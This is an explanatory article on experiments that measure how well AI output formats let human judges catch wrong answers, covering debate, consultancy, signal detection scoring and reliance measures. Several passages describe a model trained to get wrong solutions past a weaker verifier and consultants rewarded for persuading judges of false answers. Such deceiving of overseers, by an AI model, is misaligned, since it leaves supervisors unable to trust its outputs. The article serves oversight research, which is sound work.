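# Experiments that measure how checkable an AI output format is

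## What a checkability experiment is

A checkability experiment measures how well an AI output format lets people tell whether an answer is right. The experimenter collects answers, knowing which are right and which are wrong, and presents them in two or more formats, such as a verdict alone and the same verdict with its reasoning. People who do not know which answers are wrong then accept or reject each one, and the experimenter compares their error rates across formats.

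Researchers in human–computer interaction and AI safety both run such experiments. Those in human–computer interaction want to know whether explanations help people make good use of machine advice. Those in AI safety study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose abilities exceed the supervisor's. Both groups have had more reason to study output format since language models began writing out their reasoning. Engineers introduced the chain of thought, a series of written intermediate steps, because it made models more accurate, and users now read the steps as grounds for believing the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) points out that the usual tests of these steps still measure whether the model's answer is accurate or whether the steps reflect how it got there, and leave open whether a reader can use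 them to catch a mistake.

### One trial

Tom and Jerry share an apartment and want to paint three rooms, of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs 50 dollars and covers up to 400 square feet, and they will split the bill equally. How much does each pay? An AI model correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, divides by 400, gets 3.25, and rounds up to 4 gallons. It calculates a total of 200 dollars and concludes that each pays 100. Its only mistake is the division, since 1,150 divided by 400 is 2.875. Three gallons are enough, so each should pay 75 dollars.

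*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes this solution among the wrong ones written by a model after it was trained to get such solutions past a smaller model. In the paper's main experiment with people, a judge pressed "Start" and saw a problem of this kind with a proposed solution. The judge then had 45 seconds to click "True" or "False", guessing if need be, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. Nobody told the judges afterwards whether they had been right. The team collected 15,983 verdicts.

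The same solution could reach the judge in other forms:

| Form | What the judge sees below the problem |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Each of them pays 100 dollars. |
| Steps | 600 + 300 + 250 = 1,150 square feet. 1,150 / 400 = 3.25, so 4 gallons. 4 × 50 = 200 dollars. 200 / 2 = 100 dollars each. |
| Quoted source | Each of them pays 100 dollars. From the problem: a gallon "can cover up to 400 square feet". |

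A judge who sees only the bare answer must solve the problem and compare results. A judge who sees the steps can read down the lines and stop at 3.25, which cannot be right if three gallons already cover 1,200 square feet. The quotation confirms only that the AI had the right figure for the paint, but the error is in the division, which the quotation doesn't cover.

Quotation is most useful when the answer is a claim about a document, and it can take several forms. The user study in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three: the full source document, passages that a search algorithm picks out of it, and an explanation with supporting evidence that a language model writes. In a trial of *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, the participant reads a claim, then the AI's verdict and its degree of certainty, then an explanation. The participant may open up to two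 pieces of evidence, and then decides whether to rely on the verdict, setting aside any prior knowledge.

These trials share a few parts. The *output format* is the form in which an AI answer and its support reach the judge, as distinct from what the answer says. The *judge* is the person who decides whether the answer is correct. The *ground truth* is the fact of the matter, which the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, write the ground truth as G, equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the judge's verdict as y, equal to 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A verdict is right when y = G, and there are four possible outcomes:

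| | Judge accepts (y = 1) | Judge rejects (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct (G = 1) | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| Answer is wrong (G = 0) | false acceptance | correct rejection |

A judge who accepts the paint solution commits a false acceptance. Judges can also commit false rejections, by marking a correct solution as wrong. The sample task that Kirchner and colleagues print is a correct solution about the weights of some animals, and it contains the words "since the pink frog is a green toad". The final answer of 260 pounds is right, and the instructions told judges to be lenient about language, but a hurried reader could easily click "False".

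The ground truth also has to match what the judges are asked to assess. Kirchner and colleagues counted a solution as correct when its final answer was correct, but asked their judges to assess the whole solution. These two standards usually agree. However, when a faulty step happens to lead to the right answer, a careful judge who rejects the solution is marked wrong.

### Completeness and soundness

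*Checkability* is how well a format lets a judge accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. It has two halves, which in their strict form run:

- *Completeness*: for every problem, if the solution that the AI gives is correct, the judge accepts it.
- *Soundness*: for every problem and every wrong solution to it, the judge rejects that solution, even if it comes from a system that is trying to deceive.

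The wording of completeness follows Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues' earlier definition also requires the AI to solve every problem correctly, so an AI that gets some problems wrong fails even if its correct solutions are all easy to check. Kim and Lee consider this unnatural. Their definition is better for comparing formats, because how often the AI is right is a property of the AI rather than the format.

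The pair comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, an algorithm that executes every check exactly. People and language models only approximate such a verifier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person may make mistakes even when following a prescribed check. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments and accept flawed ones.

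Experiments therefore replace "every" with two rates, the share of correct answers that judges accept and the share of wrong answers that they reject. The second rate needs more caution because an experimenter can draw a fair sample of an honest AI's correct answers, but nobody can try every deception. Kirchner and colleagues accordingly claim only robustness to a limited set of attacks. Judges who reject most of the wrong answers in a sample may still accept more of those that a more determined deceiver would find.

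Completeness and soundness can also conflict. A judge who accepts everything has perfect completeness and no soundness. Closer checking can lower completeness, since each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product of the probabilities that each check goes as it should. If the AI always answers adequately and the judge carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim after five checks in a row is only about 77% (0.95 to the fifth power). A format that splits a solution into many pieces may therefore give the judge more chances both to find a mistake and to object wrongly.

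### Debate and consultancy

Two formats recur because researchers designed them for judges who cannot work out the answer alone. In *debate*, two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers hope false claims will fail because the opponent has a strong incentive to expose them. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for a single answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenter usually assigns the adviser the right or wrong answer with equal chance.

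Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as the baseline for debate. They meant it as a worst case of training models on human approval, a common practice that rewards models for merely sounding truthful if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes the dishonest case explicit and gives the judge the same even starting odds as in a debate. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge saw the same amount of argument per round in both formats. A real assistant is often right far more than half the time, so a judge's accuracy in consultancy does not predict their accuracy with such an assistant.

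### Why the judge is weaker than the AI

Most of these experiments deliberately put the judge at a disadvantage. A handicapped judge today stands in for any human who will have to supervise a system that knows more. Also, if judges can solve the problem themselves, they will reach the right verdict under any format, and the formats will look equally good. The human study by Zhu and colleagues comes close to this. It gave 19 undergraduates, who had passed a placement test, competition mathematics problems with an AI's answer. The students judged 83.6% of cases correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's justification. The sample is small, but a justification probably could not have added much for people who could do the problems without it.

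The experimenter must know the correct answers to score the judges. This rules out questions nobody can answer, so experimenters have to create the knowledge gap artificially. Michael and colleagues had their judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kirchner and colleagues limited their judges' time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, relied on a difference in expertise instead of hiding information. Laypeople chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the arguing. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.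 It did not improve after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). By design, about half of the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, which by itself would put starting accuracy near 50%.

### Why preference is a poor guide

It would be much easier to ask people which format they like than to test how well they can check it. Lim and colleagues did both. They showed 50 participants the same problems in six formats, some with a *planted error*, a mistake that the experimenters put into an otherwise correct solution. The most popular format, with 26% of the votes, had the model write a plan and then carry it out. Yet participants falsely rejected 19.2% of the correct solutions in that format, against 7.7% for a plain chain of thought, and they found the step with the planted error 57.1% of the time, against 95.5%. The format that most participants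 picked as best for critical evaluation, which splits a problem into subproblems, had the highest rate of false rejection, 20.8%. These percentages come from small samples. Each participant saw each format once in this part of the study, and 19.2% and 7.7% are what five and two mistakes in 26 judgments would give. The evidence that people can prefer a format they check less well is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking of the formats.

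Readers' ratings of a format and their accuracy in checking answers sometimes agree. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared plain written steps with three interactive displays. The display that drew the reasoning as a graph had the highest satisfaction and the highest accuracy (85.6%, against 73.5% for plain text). But readers can also rate a wrong answer highly. Khan and colleagues selected consultants' arguments to win the approval of the judge, which was another language model. As approval rose, the judge's accuracy fell, because consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from the selection than those arguing for right ones.

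### The choices an experimenter makes

Anyone who sets up such an experiment has to settle seven things. Three of the studies above settled them quite differently.

| Choice | Kirchner and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Khan and colleagues, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between AI and judge | Time and tools | None by design: undergraduates check grade-school problems | The judge cannot see the story |
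| Time or reading allowed | 45 seconds a solution | No limit | Three rounds, 900 words in all |
| Who judges | 75 contractors, four of whom the team later excluded | 125 undergraduates after exclusions | 21 annotators, kept from 30 after a test |
| Source and frequency of wrong answers | The model's own wrong solutions, about half | Planted errors, nine in ten | Assigned wrong answers: one side of each debate, half of the consultancies |
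| Comparison condition | Solutions from the model before training, and after training for correctness alone | The same reasoning as plain text | The question and answers alone; consultancy |
| Matching of formats | Same set of problems; length and wording vary | Same underlying steps in fixed templates | Same total word limit |
| Scoring | Share of right verdicts; time taken | Share of right verdicts; finding the faulty step; time; ratings | Share of right choices; calibration of confidence |

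Each row can change what the result means. Zhou and colleagues had no *answer-only condition*, in which the judge sees the question and answer with no supporting text. Their experiment can rank the interactive displays against written steps, but it cannot show whether any of them is better than working out the sum unaided. They matched the formats carefully by deriving all four from the same tagged steps, but the interactive ones also had a problem summary and colour-coded quantities, either of which could account for part of the gain.

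The frequency of wrong answers matters most when judges are scored on accuracy. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on 90% of questions, where a judge who accepts every answer scores 90% without reading any of them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, nine of the ten solutions that each participant saw were wrong, so a participant who always pressed "incorrect" would also have scored 90%, more than the average under any of the four formats. Signal detection theory deals with this by splitting accuracy into discriminability (d′), the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, and response bias, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting.

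## Scoring judges: false acceptance, false rejection and signal detection

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake, false acceptance and false rejection, and the mix depends on how many wrong answers the experimenter included. Suppose judges check answers in two formats. They accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones in format A, and 70% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones in format B. The table shows how often they reach the right verdict in each format, compared with someone who accepts every answer without reading it.

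| Share of answers that are correct | Format A | Format B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 77.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 87% | 71.5% | 90% |

The judges behave the same way in both rows. If p is the share of answers that are correct, accuracy is p times the share of correct answers accepted, plus (1 − p) times the share of wrong answers rejected. This comes to 0.60 + 0.30p for format A and 0.85 − 0.15p for format B, so format B is more accurate when fewer than about 56% of the answers are correct, and format A is more accurate when more are. The 50% row also shows each format's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Researchers can calculate it from any mix of answers.

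Real judges' accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a model's answer with an explanation but no sources were right 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, their overall accuracy would be 48% with a model that is right half the time and 72% with one that is right 90% of the time.

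A judge who hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones can also have high accuracy if most of the answers are right. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 reached the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test. But GPT-5.5 got about 80.5% of the questions right, so a judge who accepted every answer would have done nearly as well. The paper therefore also measures the share of correct answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. This difference is 50 percentage points in format A and 55 in format B.

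Which format is preferable also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For example, out of 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, judges make 40 false acceptances and 90 false rejections with format A, and 15 and 270 with format B. Format B avoids 25 false acceptances but adds 180 false rejections, so it is better only if a false acceptance does more than about seven times as much harm as a false rejection. That may well be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a film recommendation. Readers can make this comparison for their own case if a paper reports both rates, but not if it reports only accuracy, which counts both mistakes equally.

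### Discriminability and response bias

An experimenter can use signal detection theory to find out whether the two formats differ in discriminability or only in response bias. Its model places each answer on a line according to how correct it looks to the judge. Correct answers tend to lie further along the line than wrong ones, but both groups vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves. The judge sets a threshold on the line and accepts every answer beyond it.

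*Discriminability*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. *Response bias*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A threshold below the midpoint makes c negative, which means that the judge leans towards accepting. Write H for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and F for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

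d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For format A, d′ = 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53, and c = −½ (1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51. For format B, d′ = 0.52 − (−1.04) = 1.56, and c = −½ (0.52 − 1.04) = +0.26. Judges can tell correct answers from wrong ones about equally well in both formats, but they lean towards accepting in format A and towards rejecting in format B. If the model is right, persuading judges to be stricter in format A could produce much the same verdicts as format B.

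A judge's leaning can be reasonable. If 90% of the answers are correct and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge with a d′ of 1.55 is right most often at a c of about −1.42. This judge accepts 99% of the correct answers and 74% of the wrong ones, and is right 91.3% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who accepts everything. The same judge's balanced accuracy is only 62%, though it would be 78% with no leaning. Balanced accuracy gives correct and wrong answers equal weight regardless of how many there are of each, but it still depends on the judge's leaning.

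Both formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. This *equal-variance assumption* may be false. Some wrong answers are absurd and others are nearly perfect, so wrong answers could easily vary more than correct ones. Suppose the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1, the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the centres of the curves are 1.5 apart. If the threshold is at the centre of the wrong answers, the judge accepts 93% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.5. If the judge moves the threshold to the centre of the correct answers, the rates become 50% and 16%, and d′ drops to 1.0, although the judge's ability hasn't changed. Formats A and B differ by 0.77 in c, so the conclusion that they are equally checkable depends on the equal-variance assumption.

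The formulas also fail when a judge accepts all of the correct answers or none of the wrong ones, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. With only a few answers per judge, this happens often. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the count and a whole case to the total:

H* = (correct answers accepted + 0.5) / (correct answers shown + 1)

The same correction applies to F. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it on people's attempts to tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction makes the highest possible d′ depend on the number of answers. A perfect judge scores 2.77 on five correct and five wrong answers, and 3.96 on twenty of each, so a comparison of formats needs the same number of answers per judge in each format. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each participant saw one correct solution among ten, so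 the corrected H could only be 0.25 or 0.75. Pooling everyone's verdicts avoids extreme rates, but usually understates d′ when judges have different leanings. Regression models that give each judge a separate leaning handle this better.

The teammate study also let people respond "Not sure" and left those responses out of d′. If a format makes judges say "Not sure" about the hardest answers, its d′ will rise because those answers are no longer counted.

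Confidence ratings give several thresholds at once. Suppose judges rate every answer on a six-point scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right". The experimenter can first count only the top rating as acceptance, then the top two, and so on, which yields five pairs of H and F. Plotting H against F gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This area doesn't depend on bell curves or on where the judge draws the line. With equal-width bell curves, d′ = √2 × z(area), so a d′ of 1.55 goes with an area of about 0.86. Equal widths also make the plot of z(H) against z(F) a straight line with a slope of 1, so the experimenter can use the ratings to test the equal-width assumption.

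*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models tell AI-written texts from human ones, calculates d′ from the area in this way and adds a test that could also be used with human judges. The test shifts the models' leaning toward one answer by swapping the order of the two options and by stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Neither change should affect d′. If similar changes affected d′ in a study of formats, the signal detection model would be a poor fit for that task.

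### People checking AI advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these formulas to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice. They reanalysed ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. In about a third of cases, the person's own answer differed from the AI's. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

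The second figure is weak evidence that people are good at catching AI errors, because these averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. People rejected most wrong advice because they rejected most advice that contradicted them. This leaning lowered their accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The clearest example is the fake reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time. They would have done better by taking more of its advice, even without getting better at telling when it was right. In four of the datasets, some people also saw an explanation of the AI's judgment. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall effect of explanations on either discriminability or leaning, across 16 conditions and another 50,390 decisions. Many of these explanations were highlighted words or example cases, though, so the result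 may not apply to written reasoning.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI recommendations changed people's leaning but found no significant difference in discriminability. They asked 290 people to judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. A control group worked unaided. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A further group had only the tools. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Compared with the control group, c was lower by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, by 0.34 with the recommendation and explanation, and by 0.21 with the recommendation and tools. It was not significantly lower for the group with only the tools.

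This resembles formats A and B, but Benk and Miller measured something slightly different. Their H is the share of themes present that a person reported as present, not the share of correct AI answers that the person accepted. Someone who copied an AI that is right 70% of the time, whether or not the theme is present, would have an H of 70%, an F of 30% and a d′ of 1.05, which would reflect only the AI's accuracy. If H and F measured acceptance of the AI's answers, the same person would accept everything and have a d′ of zero. The lower c therefore shows that people with recommendations were readier to say that a theme was present, not that they were readier to trust the AI. Each person completed only ten training and ten test trials, so a modest difference in d′ could have gone undetected.

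An overall score can improve even when judges get no better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 points in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within what chance would produce, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as better detection. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 14 language models acting as judges.

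In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right on 60% of them.

| Support shown with the task | Agreed with a correct prediction | Recovered from a wrong prediction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
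| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Compared with the prediction alone, the probabilities made people more likely to recover from a wrong prediction and less likely to follow a correct one, which could be just a shift in how willing they were to accept predictions. The language model's explanations improved both rates by a wide margin. A shift in willingness alone can't improve both, so the conclusion doesn't depend on assumptions about bell curves or their widths. The recovery figures are not exactly rates of correct rejection, because an LSAT question has five options. Someone who rejects the model's wrong answer but chooses another wrong one has not recovered, even though they checked the answer successfully.

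### Appropriate reliance

Researchers in human–computer interaction more often measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that following correct advice proves little by itself, because the person may have had the same answer in mind already. In their procedure, a person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and then answers again. They calculate two ratios:

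- *Relative AI reliance*: among cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: among cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

They tested the measure on 200 people, who classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%).

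Without highlighting, people switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where switching was a good idea and in 28.1% of the cases where it was a bad one. This suggests that they were reluctant to switch and could barely tell when they should. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9% of bad cases in which people did not switch as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. If the two switching rates stand in for H and F, d′ is 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it, and c falls from +0.56 to +0.40. Highlighting may have helped people discriminate a little, but they remained very poor at it.

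Both ratios need to be reported, because a change in how much judges lean toward accepting the AI's advice moves them in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) seems to have found this pattern. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that pointed only to important features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all.

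The ratios also leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) says that researchers cannot infer reliance from such cases, because keeping an answer looks the same whether or not the advice had any influence. This is a serious loss for the study of output formats, because a good format ought to reveal mistakes that the person and the AI share, and the ratios don't count it when it does. They would exclude about two thirds of the cases in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

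The procedure also requires a first answer, but a layperson facing a specialist question, the situation studied in scalable oversight research, may only be able to guess. Committing to an answer may also make people more reluctant to accept a different one, in which case the procedure would itself reduce the reliance it measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, concludes that research on how far they agree with each other and hold up across domains is still limited.

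### Balanced verifiability

Zhu and colleagues devised a score, *balanced verifiability* (v_bal), that also accounts for how hard each answer is to judge without help. They first obtain a verdict from the question and the answer alone, and sort the answers into four cells.

| Cell | The answer is | Verdict from the answer alone | What the justification needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | correct | accept | keep the verdict right |
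| FN | correct | reject | overturn a false rejection |
| TN | wrong | reject | keep the verdict right |
| FP | wrong | accept | expose the error |

Next, they measure how often the verdict is right once the justification is visible, separately in each cell, and take the average:

v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

A judge who accepts everything scores 1 in the TP and FN cells and 0 in the other two, for a v_bal of 0.5, whatever the share of correct answers. Weighting the cells equally also keeps easy answers from dominating the result. But v_bal, like balanced accuracy, depends on how far judges lean toward accepting or rejecting. An increase from 0.6 to 0.7 might mean that judges catch more errors or that they reject fewer good answers, and readers need the four separate scores to tell which.

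In their human study, the undergraduates were slightly less accurate with a justification than without one. They judged answers to 40 competition problems, ten from each cell, so half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without, and never saw the same problem twice. Each condition therefore had at most 152 verdicts, and the conditions differed by about four correct verdicts, far too few to show that the justifications did harm.

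For everything else, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters, and they chose the rating procedure by comparing the models' verdicts with the students'. On bare answers, the models' immediate verdicts barely agreed with the students' (a kappa of 0.065, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but letting the models reason first raised kappa to 0.481. On answers with a justification, kappa was about the same for immediate verdicts (0.501) and reasoned ones (0.488). Zhu and colleagues therefore had the models reason before judging bare answers but not before judging answers with a justification.

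This makes v_bal hard to interpret, because both the justification and the amount of reasoning change between the baseline and the test. If a rater correctly rejects a bare answer after reasoning about it, then accepts the same answer with its justification, the justification may have misled the rater, or the rater may have needed to reason before answering. The paper's figures suggest that reasoning matters, since raters shown justifications were right 84.8% of the time when they answered immediately and 90.8% when they reasoned. Zhu and colleagues describe the arrangement as a single rater at two levels of deliberation and say that other researchers may choose different settings. A study of human judges should at least give both conditions the same time and tools. Its baseline would also have to come from different people, because someone who has judged a bare answer can't judge it afresh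 with a justification. Some answers will therefore land in the "hard" cells only because the baseline judges made chance errors.

The findings from the language-model raters concern formats and training methods that human judges also encounter, but they are only indirect evidence about people. Zhu and colleagues followed two small models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. On grade-school mathematics, Tulu's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 88.2%. They conclude that accuracy improves greatly while verifiability stagnates, but the finished model has a higher v_bal than the raw one for both model families on all four benchmarks in the tables, by between 0.05 and 0.13. Error detection did get worse for Tulu on grade-school mathematics. Among wrong answers that looked right at first, raters caught 71.7% after the model was trained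 on example answers, and 60.2% after it was trained further towards preferred answers. The overall score did not reflect this decline because raters were accepting many more of the correct answers.

Stronger models tended to have lower v_bal scores. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, OLMo2-7B was right 56% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.654, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 83% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.563. Raters caught only 5% of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers in the FP cell. Two things weaken this finding. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on harder questions, where any judge would struggle, and there may be very few of them. Qwen3 solved 98% of the competition problems, so half of its score depends on about four wrong answers out of 200. Llama4-Maverick was also a clear exception, solving 90% of the same problems with the highest v_bal of the seven models tested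 on them.

Rewriting the justifications more neatly did not reliably raise v_bal. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, a formal style and a shortened version, and all three lowered v_bal on grade-school mathematics for every model they tested, by up to 0.080. Hedging the answers raised the score very little, and hedging all of them usually worked at least as well as hedging only those the model was least confident about. In mathematics, the score did rise when a solution was compared with alternative solutions and marked where they disagreed. On factual questions, it rose when a stronger model checked each claim and added notes about mistakes. Both methods add new information to the justification, so these gains are little evidence of whether changing the presentation alone can help.

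### Finding the error and stating confidence

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. In the paint problem, someone might correctly click "False" because they mistakenly believe that 4 × 50 is not 200. *Error localization* guards against this by asking the judge to point to the faulty step. Zhu and colleagues used it to screen applicants for their human study, asking them to judge worked solutions and identify the step where any error occurred. Lim and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues used it to compare formats.

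Localization is harder to pass by a lucky guess, especially when a solution has many steps. But it applies only to wrong answers, so it does not measure false rejection. A judge who suspects every solution and is good at finding the worst step in each would do very well. Localization also favours formats that have steps. A bare answer has no step to point to, and a quotation may be accurate while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Among formats with steps, the chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of steps, and a mistake that carries through several lines may have more than one reasonable location.

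Judges can also state the probability that an answer is correct. The *Brier score* is the average of (s − G)², where s is the stated probability and G is the ground truth, 1 or 0. Lower is better. A judge who states 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the score penalizes overconfidence heavily. It also rewards *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers to which a judge assigns an 80% probability are correct.

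Calibration is useful to anyone who has to decide which answers to check again, but a judge can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. If 90% of the answers are correct, someone who says "90%" every time without reading them gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Judges who behaved as in format A and were always completely certain would score 0.13, and those in format B would score 0.285. The Brier score also combines calibration, discriminability and the error rate, so two formats can have similar scores for different reasons. In Benk and Miller's study, Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups, although the groups' leanings did.

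## Making the AI know more than the judge

The easiest way to give an AI an advantage over its judge is to let it read something the judge can't see. In a *hidden-text design*, the AI has a document, and the judge must answer a question about it using only what the AI writes or quotes. Many of these experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages are mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has four possible answers, and experimenters usually keep only the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting. They also choose hard questions, which most people got wrong after skimming the passage but right after reading it properly.

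One QuALITY question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group of humans. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong one is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The story is fiction, so general knowledge doesn't help a judge who hasn't read it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a debate over a question like this went as follows:

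1. The judge read the question and both answers and stated how probable each one was.
2. Two debaters, who had the story in front of them, each wrote an opening statement of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of those characters could be quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was word for word.
3. The judge wrote a comment or question, revised the probabilities, and either stopped or paid a small penalty for another round.
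4. In each further round, one debater replied and then the other. The judge's last probabilities counted as the verdict.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% scored −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who put 90% on the right answer scored about −0.25, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer would have scored about −3.4. The penalty discourages long debates, in which debaters could eventually reveal the entire story and remove the judge's disadvantage. Debates between people revealed 3.5% of the story on average.

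An experimenter can instead choose judges who know less, or reason less well, than the AI, without hiding any information from them. This is closer to the situation that scalable oversight research studies. Carro and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' argument in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) that a superhuman AI would probably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge together, whereas a hidden document imitates only one of these advantages. However, judges then bring their own beliefs, and some already know the answer, so the experimenter has to measure what they thought beforehand.

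### From written arguments to live debate

The earliest of these experiments limited the judges' time with the text instead of hiding it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to read QuALITY passages and argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had the whole passage but only 90 seconds to use it. They rotated through three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with both sides' quotations, and the passage with quotations and arguments. They could click a quotation to jump to its place in the passage. The table shows how often they chose the right answer, grouped by which readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

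| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage | Passage and quotations | Passage, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5. The arguments may have failed because the writers worked independently, so neither could point out what was wrong with the other's case. Also, 21 of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

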